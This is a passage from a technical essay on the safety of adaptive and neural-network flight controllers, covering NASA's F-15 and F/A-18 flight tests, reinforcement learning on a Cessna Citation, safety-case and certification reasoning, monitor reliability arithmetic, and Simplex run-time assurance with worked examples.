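Pilot B's two ratings of 7 came from pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's motion and keep it swinging. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the cause by putting the weights recorded in flight into a model of the aircraft and changing them one at a time. A weight that fed roll commands into the pitch axis had grown to 0.33. It reduced the unwanted pitching, as intended, but also distorted the roll response. Another weight, in the roll network, could have corrected the distortion if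 it had moved from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5.

That weight hardly moved because of its dead zone, which engineers had sized for a healthy aircraft to prevent learning from trivial errors. Formation flying mostly exercises pitch, and the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating, so the dead zone also prevented the learning that was needed. A weight limit may also have restricted the benefit in pitch, since one of the pitch weights generally reached its limit during these tasks.

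None of the papers on these flights gives the number of times a monitor disengaged the network. Bomben and colleagues mention "a few" disengagements, which suggests that they were uncommon, but the rate is unknown because the paper doesn't say how many times pilots engaged the system.

### The redesigned network

Burken and colleagues found a deeper fault in one of the network's inputs, which included the output of the conventional error compensation, $U_{dd}$. Both $U_{dd}$ and the learning signal $Z$ came from the tracking error, so they usually had the same sign, and the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction. In effect, the network responded to every kind of error by increasing the gain.

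Delay made this worse, because commands took four or five computer frames, or 0.05 to 0.06 seconds, to pass between the network and the flight computer. When the pilot moved the stick, the delay produced a tracking error that the network could not remove. This error made the weight grow, the higher gain caused oscillations, and the oscillations produced more error. Eventually the oscillations could continue after the pilot had stopped moving the stick. The large dead zones and weight limits were partly meant to contain the weight's growth.

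The redesign made five changes:

- The inputs no longer included $U_{dd}$. The network used the reference model's acceleration instead.
- Each axis had one dead zone, where the old design had 23 across the three axes. The old ones had let some weights learn while blocking others on the same axis. The new roll dead zone was 2 deg/s.
- The yaw network learned from errors in sideslip, in place of a signal derived from the rudder command.
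- Learning slowed down during large commands.
- At each step, the software slightly reduced every weight, so that weights the network did not need would shrink.

The fourth change replaced the fixed adaptation gain $G$ with

$$\hat{G}=\frac{G}{1+B_a^{T}RB_a}$$

where $R$ is a matrix that engineers tune. When the network's inputs $B_a$ are small, $\hat{G}$ is close to $G$. When they are large, the denominator grows and the weights change more slowly. This reduces learning during abrupt manoeuvres, when delays and limits cause the largest errors.

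The team compared the original and redesigned networks in flight with the left stabilator frozen at trim. In banks from one side to the other, the largest roll-rate error was about 14 deg/s without a network, about the same or worse with the original, and 7 deg/s with the redesign. The average rating for fine tracking in formation was 4 without a network, 5 with the original and 3 with the redesign.

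The ratings are weaker evidence than the tracking errors. The original network's average of 5 appears to come from just two ratings, a 3 and a 7, and Burken and colleagues say that a definitive result would need more data. They also averaged the roll and pitch tracking errors over the bank manoeuvres to allow for differences in how pilots moved the stick, and the redesign still did best.

The improvement also required the redesigned network to issue much larger roll commands than the original. A tighter cap on its authority might therefore have removed much of the benefit.

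### Simpler controllers on the F/A-18

In April 2009 NASA asked industry and universities for ideas for further adaptive-control flights. One recommendation was to try much simpler controllers, which would be easier to verify. Hanson and colleagues tested three on the F/A-18, each added to a conventional dynamic-inversion controller:

- **Simple.** This version had essentially one adjustable number in pitch and one in roll.
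- **Damped.** This version used the same numbers, but its update law resisted excessive adaptation and slowed learning during large motions.
- **Extended.** This version added another number on each axis to cancel outside disturbances.

The tests took place inside the Class B envelope, with the production control laws as the fallback. The simulated damage favoured the adaptive controllers because it corresponded closely to the parameters they could adjust. Engineers cut the aircraft's pitch damping by 80% in one test, and in another cut its roll damping by 117%, which reversed its sign.

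Two pilots chased another aircraft through 2 g turns while their own aircraft had reduced pitch damping. All three adaptive controllers improved the ratings for initially lining up the target but made little difference to fine tracking. Without adaptation, one pilot had to work so hard in pitch that the aircraft lost too much airspeed to finish the task.

Small tracking errors did not guarantee good handling. In one case, the damped version followed its reference model about as closely as the conventional controller did on a healthy aircraft, but the pilot still gave it a worse rating, 5 compared with 2 for the healthy aircraft. He had been holding the rudder against the stick, which left a steady roll error. The controller kept adapting to that error and made the aircraft less stable in roll, although the simulated damage was in pitch.

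The same fault caused a severe oscillation in the test with reversed roll damping. The F/A-18 was flying in formation, and air swirling off the other aircraft's wingtip pushed it steadily to one side. The adjustable number had already reached the value that canceled the damage. Within a few seconds, the steady error drove it to zero, which restored the damage's full effect, and then to the opposite value, which doubled that effect.

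Capping the size or speed of commands does not fix this fault, because even modest commands with the wrong sign can remove an aircraft's damping. Hanson and colleagues propose filtering steady errors out of the roll controller's inputs, as they had already done in pitch to prevent poor adaptation in long turns.

The extended version restored Level 1 fine tracking with the roll damage, but it made the healthy aircraft handle worse. A pilot rated it 5 for lining up a target in the healthy aircraft, because the disturbance correction altered his pitch commands and made the response less predictable. This did not meet the engineers' "do no harm" requirement for the healthy aircraft.

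*Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity* (Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues) reports tests of the same controllers with two other failures. In one, sideways stick movements also produced pitch commands. Three pilots gave the conventional controller Level 2 ratings for lining up with the other aircraft. For fine tracking, the extended version received the same ratings as the conventional controller on a healthy aircraft.

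The other failure was a left stabilator frozen at zero degrees, slightly away from trim. None of the adaptive controllers improved the ratings for lining up. In fine tracking, one pilot gave every controller the same rating. The other pilot preferred the simple version but found no improvement with the damped or extended ones, even though all three greatly reduced the roll tracking error.

Schaefer and colleagues conclude that the controllers improved performance by roughly 50%. Their comparison averages the ratings for both failures, although the controllers had a large benefit for the coupling failure and no clear benefit for the stabilator failure. As on the F-15, the stabilator failure was mild, and pilots could meet the target for fine tracking with the conventional controller.

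### A limit on a multiplier

NASA's Space Launch System rocket uses an adaptive controller that is not a neural network and has a different kind of limit. The F-15's network added its own command to the conventional one. The rocket's algorithm multiplies the output of a conventional controller:

$$u=k\,u_0,\qquad k_{min}\le k\le k_{max}$$

where $u_0$ is the conventional command and $k$ is the adaptive gain. If the conventional command is zero, so is the result, whatever the value of $k$. The algorithm cannot create a hardover by itself, although it can amplify a large command that is already there. Setting $k$ to 1 restores the conventional controller exactly, without a switch to a separate set of laws.

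Engineers can also check the permitted range with ordinary stability analysis. If $k$ may vary between one half and two, about 6 dB in either direction, the conventional design needs a gain margin of more than 6 dB both ways. The F-15 with a canard multiplier of −1.00 and no network would have failed this check, because its gain could fall by only 3.1 dB. Passing the check at every fixed value of $k$ does not fully prove stability, because a gain that changes quickly can destabilise a system that is stable at each fixed value.

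This arrangement uses a multiplier, so unlike the F-15's network, it cannot add a new link between pitch and roll to cancel the effects of a jammed stabilator. It is closer in form to the X-15's MH-96, which also adjusted gains.

According to *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18*, the adaptive algorithm was the only part of the rocket's autopilot design that had not flown before these tests. The F/A-18 could closely imitate a launch vehicle's motion, and its pilot could return to the production control laws, whereas a rocket in flight has no equivalent fallback. Engineers chose scenarios to check that the algorithm improved performance when the vehicle behaved unexpectedly and did no harm when the vehicle behaved normally, and they judged both checks successful.

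### Reinforcement learning on a Cessna Citation

In 2022 and 2023, researchers from the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology flew a Cessna Citation II with a controller that learned almost everything during flight. The aircraft is a business jet certified to the European standard for large aeroplanes. The controller used reinforcement learning, in which software improves its behaviour according to a running score. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) describe the design in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*.

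The controller started each trial with no model of the aircraft and kept nothing from previous trials. For the first 20 to 25 seconds it moved the surfaces in a set pattern and estimated how the aircraft responded:

$$\Delta x_{k+1}\approx F\,\Delta x_k+G\,\Delta u_k$$

Here $\Delta x_k$ is the latest change in the aircraft's motion, $\Delta u_k$ is the change in surface position, and $F$ and $G$ are the matrices that the software estimates. (This $G$ is unrelated to the F-15's adaptation gain.) The controller then chose surface movements to minimise a cost:

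$$J_k=e_k^{T}Qe_k+u_k^{T}Ru_k+\gamma J_{k+1}$$

The controller's cost function penalises the tracking error $e_k$, the surface deflection $u_k$ and future costs. Engineers chose the weightings $Q$ and $R$ and the discount factor $\gamma$. In simulation, tracking was uneven across speeds when $Q$ was fixed, so they varied it with dynamic pressure, which is a form of scheduling, even though the controller was meant to work without a model of the aircraft.

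#### What the trials showed

*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) lists 36 trials, seven of which did not meet the design specifications. Five of the failures came in the first ten trials, when the controller learned a model, trained on it and then flew with fixed values. In two of these failures, the software had estimated parts of the model with the wrong sign. This is dangerous because a controller with the wrong sign for $G$ moves the surface in the direction that increases the error. In two others, the aircraft drifted away from level flight.

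The team then let all three stages run together, so that the controller kept learning as it flew. Only two of the remaining 26 trials failed. In both, the pilots had extended the flaps to 15°, then to 40°, and retracted them while the controller was flying. The controller handled simpler changes in flight, such as lowering and raising the landing gear or moving the flaps to 15° and back.

The pass mark was lenient enough that several trials passed despite oscillating. The software tracked automatically generated pitch or roll rates, one axis at a time, while the surfaces for the other axis stayed at trim. The researchers did not test faults, resistance to turbulence or handling qualities. They used flaps and landing gear as substitutes for damage, although designers already understand how these change an aircraft. The trials are good evidence that a controller can learn to fly an intact aircraft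 within half a minute, but they do not yet show that it could rescue a damaged one.

#### What bounded the controller

The Citation's main protection was its conventional control system. Cables connect the pilots' controls to the surfaces, and the experimental computer could move the surfaces only through the autopilot's servo motors, which engage through clutches. If the learned controller went wrong, a safety pilot could take over and fly by hand. Weiser and colleagues write that Delft's experimental fly-by-wire system, which drove the servos, had its own certification for use in the aircraft.

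This fallback was more independent than the F-15's because it needed no second set of control laws, and a fault in the experimental computer could not disable the cables. However, it relied on a pilot to recognise the problem in time, whereas the F-15's limiter could react within a tenth of a second. A pilot may also mistake a harmless disturbance for a fault. Weiser and colleagues warn that a jolt when a new control law engages can alarm the crew into disengaging it too early, so before flying each controller, they checked in simulation that it engaged smoothly.

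The X-62's Guardrails system put more of this protection into software, but in its 2024 flights the commands it had to restrain came from pilots rather than a learned controller. Those flights tested an automatic backup, whereas the Citation trials tested learning in flight with a person as the backup.

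## Which software the safety argument rested on

With the floating limiter in place, NASA's engineers needed evidence before flight about a short piece of conventional code, the constants in its tables, and the simulator they had used to choose those constants. They did not have to show that a learning network on a single-string computer would never send a dangerous command. The limiter provided no evidence, however, that the network would fly the aircraft well.

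Rushby (2008), in *Safety Cases for Certification*, divides a safety case into claims about the system, evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. He objects that standards usually define only the evidence, which makes it hard to tell whether the evidence serves its purpose. The F-15 team's papers do not set out a safety case in this form, but they describe enough of the design and testing to reconstruct its main claims:

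| Relation to the network | Claim | Software or model it rests on | Evidence given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved off it | No full hardover reaches the surfaces | Floating limiter | Simulated hardovers peaked at about 2.5 g with the limiter, 8.5 to 11 g without |
| Moved off it | Loads stay within limits | Floating limiter and loads model | Hardovers at half-second intervals, with a cutoff at 80% of design limit load |
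| New | The limiter's code is correct | Limiter code | The same simulations, but no separate account of code verification |
| New | Its constants suit every test condition | Tables of constants | Tuning and load checks in the simulator |
| New | The simulator and loads model are accurate | Both models | Comparison with flight motion and measured loads |
| New | The monitor is independent of the network | Flight control computers | Separate computers, and faults inserted in the simulator |
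| New | The handover is safe | Switching logic and baseline laws | Simulator transients of 0.08 g or less, and deliberate disengagements in flight |
| Stayed with it | It improves handling | Network | Mixed pilot ratings |
| Stayed with it | It causes no oscillation inside the limiter's window | Network and its settings | Flight results contradicted this |
| Stayed with it | It is available when needed | Network, research computer and limiter | A few disengagements under aggressive flying, at an unknown rate |

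The claims that moved were about the worst harm the network was likely to do. Moving them meant the team had to justify five new claims, but engineers could check all five before flight with established methods. They could not check the network's weights this way, because the weights depended on errors that had not happened yet.

Rushby (2008) writes in *Runtime Certification* that certifiers traditionally want to examine software and all its evidence in finished form, but adaptive software keeps changing in operation. He proposes moving some of the checking to run time. The floating limiter applied this principle by checking each network command as it arrived.

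### The class of each computer's software

Bosworth, the project's chief engineer, lists the adaptive algorithm as Class B software and the control laws as Class A. According to Nelson's *Certification Processes for Safety-Critical and Mission-Critical Aerospace Software* (2003), a failure of Class A software at NASA Dryden would endanger the aircraft and its pilot, whereas after a Class B failure the project might lose its data but the pilot could still fly and land safely. Dryden tested Class A software more stringently.

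Class B differs from DO-178B's Level B. Level B covers failures that could cause serious or fatal injuries, so software that could only spoil a research flight would rank lower on the DO-178B scale. NASA Dryden later modified the agency's software classes, partly to make them easier to trace to DO-178.

The network met the definition of Class B only because the floating limiter stopped its false commands. With the limiter off, one simulated hardover took the forward fuselage to more than twice its design limit load. Software that can do that endangers the aircraft and pilot, so without the limiter the network would have been Class A. Bosworth does not state this reasoning, but he names the limiter as the protection right after giving the two classes.

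The limiter was almost certainly Class A, because Bosworth and Williams-Hayes place the limits and safety monitors in the flight-critical control law processor. A limiter built to a lower standard could also hardly have justified the network's lower class. Neither Bosworth nor Larson and colleagues assign the limiter a separate class.

Boeing's Phantom Works wrote the baseline and research control laws, while the Institute for Scientific Research wrote the network's software. This division made it less likely that one programmer's misunderstanding would affect both the control laws and the network.

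The flight control system's four channels gave less protection against software mistakes than against processor failures. If one processor failed, the other three could outvote it, but all four presumably ran the same program, so a mistake in the limiter's code would appear in every channel at once. The limiter acted only on the network's commands, so it could not catch a mistake in the research control laws that received them.

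### Verifying the network's software

Project staff verified the network's software themselves, in a simulator that included the real research computer and a working cockpit. According to Larson and colleagues, the staff wrote each absolute requirement as a "shall" statement and prepared a test procedure for it. Scripts supplied the inputs and recorded the outputs so that engineers could repeat a test exactly. The test conductor and a witness each marked the result as a pass or fail.

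Scripts could not verify every requirement. For one test card, an engineering pilot had to judge whether the aircraft handled acceptably away from its usual flight condition with the network engaged. Other tests covered the data bus, the paths through the program, simulated structural loads and the response to deliberate faults.

When a test failed, the team wrote a discrepancy report and carried on with the remaining tests. It sorted the reports into required fixes, minor limitations and problems that a change of procedure could avoid. No failure was serious enough to halt testing while programmers wrote a new version. The team corrected some problems at the end by changing settings, then repeated a selection of tests. It left others unfixed because they were minor and correcting them would have meant building a new program.

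Engineers could change the gains, dead zones, weight limits and various options in configuration files without recompiling the program. A software tool fetched the files from the research computer, replaced any that engineers had changed, recalculated their checksums and packed them for loading. Checksums can detect corrupted files, but they don't check whether the values in them are sensible.

Changing a learning controller's settings can alter the aircraft's behaviour as much as rewriting its code, with far less work. On the F-15, a dead zone of the wrong size had stopped the network from correcting a roll oscillation, although the program was working as designed. The limiter made it reasonable to keep the settings easy to change because it did not depend on their being right.

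Larson and colleagues publish a table in which the names of the limiter's constants contain "conf_file", which suggests that these constants also came from a configuration file. The paper does not say where that file was stored or who could change it. If it was stored on the research computer, a fault there might have loosened the limits as well as corrupting the network's commands.

### What engineers could establish about the limiter

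A few lines of algebra can cover every command that the network might send to the limiter. At each time step, the upper bound is the smaller of two values, one of which is the previous bound plus the permitted drift. Whatever the other value is, the bound therefore satisfies

$$UB(n)\le UB(n-1)+R_d\,[t(n)-t(n-1)]$$

Adding up these steps from the start gives

$$UB(n)\le UB(0)+R_d\,[t(n)-t(0)]$$

The limiter never passes a command above $UB(n)$, so this inequality caps the output however the network behaves, even if the research computer sends random numbers. No comparable proof was possible for the network, because a proof that its weights stay bounded doesn't show that its commands are safe.

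The algebra assumes that the code follows the formula. To check this at Level A, DO-178B requires modified condition/decision coverage, a demanding test in which engineers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Nelson notes that a decision with $N$ separate conditions needs at least $N+1$ tests. Suppose the limiter disengages if a command is out of range, or if the command is clamped and the counter has expired. That rule has three conditions, so it needs at least four tests.

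Such tests suit a limiter, because it mainly chooses between passing, clamping and disengaging. Engineers learn much less from them about a network that mainly multiplies and adds, because a test can run every line of the network's program while trying only one set of weights. Larson and colleagues report testing the paths through that program, but do not say whether anyone applied the stricter Level A criterion to the limiter.

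#### The constants

Correct code can still use the wrong constants. The limiter chose its drift rates according to the simulated failure, and its final roll rate ranged from 100 deg/s³ for the canard failures to 850 deg/s³ for a stabilator frozen at +4 degrees. With a window of 200 deg/s² and a persistence time of 0.25 seconds, the largest sudden roll command that could pass was

$$200+100\times0.25=225\ \text{deg/s}^2\quad\text{or}\quad200+850\times0.25\approx413\ \text{deg/s}^2$$

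Choosing the wrong row of the table could therefore almost double the size of a hardover that got through the limiter, even if the limiter's code had no faults.

#### The simulator

The team had chosen these constants in a simulator, so the constants' safety depended on how closely the simulator matched the aircraft. To check the match, engineers fed the simulator the pilot's recorded stick, pedal and throttle movements from one flight at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet, with the left stabilator frozen at trim. Larson and colleagues found that the angle of attack, bank angle and rotation rates matched very well. Only the network's yaw command, which was very small, differed noticeably.

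Other flights revealed errors in the aerodynamic model. Bosworth reports that changing the canard gain destabilised the aircraft less than the model had predicted, and that the team was preparing a software change to make the simulated failure more severe. This error was probably on the safe side for structural loads, since a more stable aircraft resists a false command more strongly. But it shows that one close match did not validate the model for every failure. The 20% margin on loads was meant to cover such errors, but the published comparison does not show whether 20% was enough.

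#### Independence from the network

The floating limiter used only the network's command, the time and the selected failure, with no data from aircraft sensors. A bad sensor could therefore cause errors in the network's command without also making the limiter malfunction.

Pick-a-Limit was less independent because it monitored the aircraft's measured motion, including sideslip. The F-15 team doubted the sideslip signal enough that they gave some versions of the network a choice of four sources for it. A wrong sideslip reading could have made the network send a bad command and, if both systems used the same source, kept Pick-a-Limit from detecting the result.

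### Claims that only the network could meet

A limiter can reduce the harm from a bad command but can't correct it. One pilot encountered roll oscillations with the network engaged. The limiter was not designed to stop the kind of commands that caused them, so they were not a limiter failure.

The size of the window shows how much oscillation could pass. Suppose the network's roll command swings between +100 and −100 deg/s² at 4 radians per second, or once every 1.6 seconds. An aircraft that followed it perfectly would reach a roll rate of

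$$\frac{100}{4}=25\ \text{deg/s}$$

in each direction, and its wings would rock by about 6 degrees either side of level. With the window centred on zero, the command never comes near the edge at 200 deg/s². The roll rate also stays well inside both Pick-a-Limit envelopes. The aircraft would be very hard to fly in formation, yet neither monitor would have a reason to act.

Engineers therefore still had to test whether the network learned well. Bosworth reports some encouraging results: the weights moved in the right direction, and turbulence and sensor noise did not disrupt the learning. This evidence came from flight, after the limiter had made it acceptable to engage the network.

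The last claim, that the network is available when needed, depended on both sides. Either a failure of the single research computer or an unnecessary disengagement would remove the network's help.

### How reliable the monitor and backup would have to be

Larson and colleagues give no failure rate for the research computer and no numerical safety target. For critical functions on civil aircraft, the usual target is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain this figure using a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If each aircraft has ten critical systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are 100 possible failures. To expect none of them in the life of the fleet, engineers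 must limit each to about one in a billion hours.

Suppose a network on such an aircraft sends a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours. The highest acceptable probability $q$ that the protection fails on any one of these occasions is

$$q=\frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-3}}=10^{-6}$$

The monitor and backup together may therefore fail only once in a million demands. This allowance includes both cases where the monitor misses the command and cases where the monitor catches it but the handover goes wrong. If engineers divide the allowance equally, each kind of failure may occur once in two million demands.

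Testing can hardly show a failure probability this low. For 95% confidence that the probability is below $q$, engineers need about $3/q$ random tests without a failure, or three million for $q = 10^{-6}$. The F-15 team ran 40 hardovers in a 20-second manoeuvre, so three manoeuvres of that length would give 120 runs for each test condition. Even if those runs had been random samples and all had passed, they would show only that the failure probability is below about one in 40, at the same confidence.

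Running three million 20-second tests one after another on flight hardware would take nearly two years. A large bank of computers could simulate them much faster, so the number of runs is not the main obstacle. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the tests must occur in the same proportions as the real events, and that engineers must be able to tell reliably whether each test passed. They think this kind of testing can feasibly provide strong evidence for failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000.

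Nobody knows those proportions for a learning network. A fault might make the command jump, climb steadily or oscillate, and it might happen in level flight or in a hard turn. The published F-15 loads tests used only jumps. An error in the simulator would also affect every run, so more runs would not reveal it.

### A monitor that may be perfect

If a network fails once in 1,000 hours and its monitor misses one failure in 1,000, multiplying the two rates does not give a valid failure rate for the combination when both parts are known to have faults. Littlewood and Rushby explain that some situations are harder than others, and a situation that causes one part to fail is more likely to cause the other to fail too. On the F-15, for example, an abrupt manoeuvre could disturb the network's learning and also leave the airframe with less strength to spare for a false command.

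Their alternative is to make the monitor so simple that it may have no dangerous faults, and so may never fail however long it operates. They call such a monitor "possibly perfect". Engineers can't be certain that a monitor is perfect, so they estimate the probability $P_B$ that it is imperfect.

This probability can be multiplied by the network's failure rate. Whether the monitor contains a fault is a fixed fact about its design, and learning that fact would not help anyone predict whether the network will fail in the next hour. Littlewood and Rushby also assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect monitor misses every failure. The rate of undetected failures is then at most

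$$R\le M_1+F_A\,P_B$$

where $F_A$ is the network's failure rate and $M_1$ is the rate of failures caused by anything the network and monitor share, such as a sensor.

They suggest that values of $P_B$ between one in 100 and one in 10,000 are credible. With a network that fails once in 1,000 hours, even the best of these gives

$$10^{-3}\times10^{-4}=10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}$$

This is 100 times worse than the civil target, before counting shared faults or failed handovers. To meet the target, the network itself would have to send a dangerous command no more than once in 100,000 hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 hours of testing without a dangerous command, or 34 years of continuous running on one computer.

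On these figures, a very good limiter could relax the network's reliability requirement by a factor of 10,000, but the network's own reliability would still matter. It would matter less if engineers could justify a smaller $P_B$. Littlewood and Rushby are hopeful about this because software developed to the highest aviation levels has a good record in service. The floating limiter is a plausible candidate for a smaller $P_B$, since its rules are short and engineers can prove some of its properties directly.

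#### What the probability means

A $P_B$ of one in 10,000 expresses how strongly an assessor doubts the monitor's design, not the fraction of bad commands the monitor misses. If the doubt is justified, every aircraft with that monitor has the same fault from its first flight.

Engineers cannot claim that a monitor is perfect if they know it has a dangerous fault. Littlewood and Rushby say that if final testing reveals one, engineers must replace the whole monitor. The F-15 team flew with minor discrepancies, which was compatible with using a network that everyone expected to fail occasionally. Flying that way would be compatible with a possibly perfect limiter only if none of the discrepancies affected safety.

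The assessor's doubts about the network and the monitor may also be linked. An assessor who sees the network fail a test may suspect the requirements that both designs share, and trust the monitor less. A follow-up paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extends the argument to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", but this dependence remains a problem.

#### A perfect monitor of the wrong thing

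Code without errors may still check for the wrong thing. On American Airlines Flight 903, the fault-detection system worked as its designers had specified but rejected real roll rates. The floating limiter had a similar weakness, since aggressive flying could trigger it and a false command that grew slowly could stay within its window.

Littlewood and Rushby do not count this kind of error as imperfection. A warning sign matches the real danger better in some events than in others, so engineers have to measure the error as a failure rate. That brings back the testing problem that the possibly perfect monitor was meant to avoid.

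They recommend monitoring properties taken directly from the safety case. For the F-15, the obvious property was that structural loads stay within limits. The team had tried and abandoned an onboard loads monitor. The floating limiter was much easier to verify, but it checked something less directly related to the danger.

A monitor must also be able to act on what it detects. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost two engines on 8 February 2005 because their tanks had run dry, although the aircraft had plenty of fuel elsewhere. The computer that controlled fuel transfer could not put its commands on the data bus. A separate device measured the low fuel level, but the warning system used its reading only if both fuel computers had failed. On the F-15, the flight control computers could clamp or disengage the network without waiting for the research computer to report a fault.

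#### The cost of false alarms

Adding a monitor creates a new risk, since it can disengage a network that is working properly. Littlewood and Rushby calculate this risk separately, because a monitor may be perfect at catching failures and still raise false alarms. They suggest that if a false alarm is dangerous, the probability that the monitor can raise one at all might have to be as low as one in a million. Thoroughly testing the monitor for false alarms could relax that requirement to around one in 1,000.

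On the F-15, a false alarm from the limiter returned the pilot to familiar control laws in a healthy aircraft, so the limiter's reliability requirement could be modest. If the aircraft had damage that the baseline laws could not handle, the same false alarm could be catastrophic, and the limiter would have to meet a much higher reliability requirement even if its code were the same.

### Research clearance and certification credit

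Littlewood and Rushby note that aircraft guidelines already allow something similar to the F-15's arrangement. A system that needs Level A assurance can combine a Level C operational channel with a Level A monitor. The F-15 had Class B software behind a limiter that was probably Class A. NASA never asked a certification authority whether a civil network could qualify for the same reduction in assurance level on that basis.

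Dryden approved its own research flights. Nelson describes a review by the project team, a second review by engineers from outside the project, and a final decision by Dryden's airworthiness and flight safety board. The board's chair could approve the flights alone, consult a small group of experts, convene the full board or order a formal independent review. Nelson calls this process certification, but it cleared particular research flights and did not establish that the software met DO-178B.

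A civil developer would have faced further questions, including one about the tool that generated the network's code. Engineers designed the network as a block diagram in Simulink, and the tool converted the diagram into C. Under DO-178B, a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software may need qualification, which requires evidence that it does not introduce errors. Larson and colleagues describe comparing the generated code with the original model on test cases, but not qualifying the tool.

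Even if a certifier accepted the limiter as grounds for moving the network from Level A to Level C, the paperwork would not shrink much. Nelson counts 66 DO-178B objectives at Level A and 62 at Level C. The developer could skip the most demanding coverage tests and some independent checks, but would still have to write requirements and test cases for a controller that learns in flight.

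## Computing when the backup must take over

Pick-a-Limit's thresholds marked the edge of the F-15's test envelope, but they did not show whether the baseline control laws could still recover an aircraft that had crossed it. In the Simplex architecture, engineers calculate the set of states from which the backup controller can recover, and a decision module switches to the backup before the aircraft leaves that set.

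*The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) addresses a different problem: how to upgrade control software while the system it controls keeps running. The new version might contain mistakes, so a trusted controller has to be ready to take over. The method was demonstrated on a standard semiconductor manufacturing process.

Lui Sha generalised the idea in a 2001 article on using simplicity to control complexity. He restates it in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with the example of sorting a list. A fast, unverified sorting program runs first, and a small verified routine lets it rearrange the items but not change them. If the result is out of order or late, a slow verified program sorts the list instead. The final list is always correct, however many mistakes the fast program contains.

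Control commands are harder to check because often nobody can say which command is correct. Under Sha's rule, the monitor rejects any command that might make the system unstable and gives the rest "the benefit of doubt". His in-service example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on the 747's control laws. The aircraft should stay within the secondary controller's stability envelope even while the normal controller is flying it.

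### The recoverable region

A state can be within every limit even when it is too late to avoid violating one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, an Air Force tutorial, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall, heading toward it at 100 miles per hour, that can't stop in time. If the car's maximum deceleration is 1 unit, it can stop within distance $d$ only if its speed $v$ satisfies $v^2\le 2d$.

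*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable region as a set of permitted states from which the backup controller can keep the system inside that set forever. Unlike Pick-a-Limit's thresholds, this definition allows for momentum.

Engineers often find such a region with a Lyapunov function, $V(x)$. It is zero at the state the backup is aiming for, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the backup is in control, much like the energy of a pendulum slowed by friction. A system that starts with $V$ below some value $c$ therefore stays below it, and the recoverable region is

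$$R=\{x: V(x)\le c\}$$

Engineers make $c$ as large as they can without including a state that breaks a limit or needs a stronger command than the actuators can deliver.

The tutorial works this out for a mass on a damped spring, whose position $x_1$ and speed $x_2$ must both stay between −1 and 1. Its Lyapunov function is

$$V=1.2x_1^2+0.2x_1x_2+1.1x_2^2,\qquad \dot V=-0.2x_1^2-2x_2^2$$

The rate of change $\dot V$ is negative everywhere except at rest, as required. The states with $V\le1$ form an ellipse that covers about 69% of the permitted square. Some states outside the ellipse are also recoverable, so a monitor that relied on it would sometimes switch to the backup unnecessarily.

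At each time step the decision module predicts the next state, $F(x,u_L)$, from the present state $x$ and the learned controller's command $u_L$. It then chooses

$$u=\begin{cases}u_L & \text{if } F(x,u_L)\in R\\ u_B & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $u_B$ is the backup's command. If the system starts in $R$, the backup can recover it immediately. Any command that the module accepts leads to another state in $R$, so the backup can still recover the system at the next check, and so on indefinitely.

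### A worked example

Suppose that an aircraft's deviation $x$ from its intended attitude obeys

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x+u$$

where $u$ is the control command. Left alone, the deviation grows, as it would on an unstable aircraft like the F-15 with its canards fixed. The backup can command at most 1 in either direction.

At $x=1$ the backup's strongest correction only holds the deviation steady. Beyond that point the deviation grows whatever the backup does. A trip limit at $|x|=2$ is therefore useless, because the backup would take over too late to recover the aircraft.

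The Lyapunov function $V=x^2$ gives the same answer. With the backup pushing as hard as it can against the deviation,

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=-2|x|\,(1-|x|)$$

which is negative for any deviation between 0 and 1. The recoverable region is $|x|<1$.

Switching at 1 would be too late, because the computer checks only at intervals. If the learned controller commands up to $m$ in the wrong direction for an interval $h$, the deviation grows from $x$ to $(x+m)e^{h}-m$. Keeping that below 1 requires a switch at

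$$x_s=(1+m)e^{-h}-m$$

With a check every 0.1 seconds and full authority for the learned controller ($m=1$), the threshold is 0.8097. Capping that controller at 0.3 raises it to 0.8763. Engineers should round such figures down, since a threshold of 0.81 or 0.88 would be slightly too late. The benefit of the cap depends on how often the computer checks:

| Time between checks | Switch at, full authority | Switch at, command capped at 0.3 |
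|---|---|---|
| 0.0125 s | 0.975 | 0.983 |
| 0.1 s | 0.809 | 0.876 |
| 0.5 s | 0.213 | 0.488 |

The limiter reduces the harm that a bad command can do between checks, so the monitor can wait longer before switching. With checks every half-second, the cap more than doubles the range in which the learned controller can operate. Reversion is still necessary because a constant false command of 0.3, which is within the cap, would carry the aircraft from zero deviation past the point of no return in about 1.5 seconds.

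The cap also means that a controller limited to 0.3 cannot by itself correct a deviation larger than 0.3. A cap this tight makes sense only if the learned command is a correction added to a conventional one, as on the F-15. In that case, the conventional command would normally oppose the deviation, so the threshold of 0.876 would be conservative.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common shortcut, which shrinks the region by the fastest possible change multiplied by the time between checks. Inside the region, the deviation can change by at most 2 per second, or 1.3 with the cap, so for checks every 0.1 seconds the shortcut gives 0.80 and 0.87, close to the exact values. But for checks every half-second with full authority, it gives zero, so the learned controller could never fly.

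A monitor that examines the actual command can be less strict. At a deviation of 0.9, a command of −0.5 leads to a deviation of 0.942 at the next check. The backup can still recover from there, so the monitor can allow the command.

#### Errors in the model and the sensors

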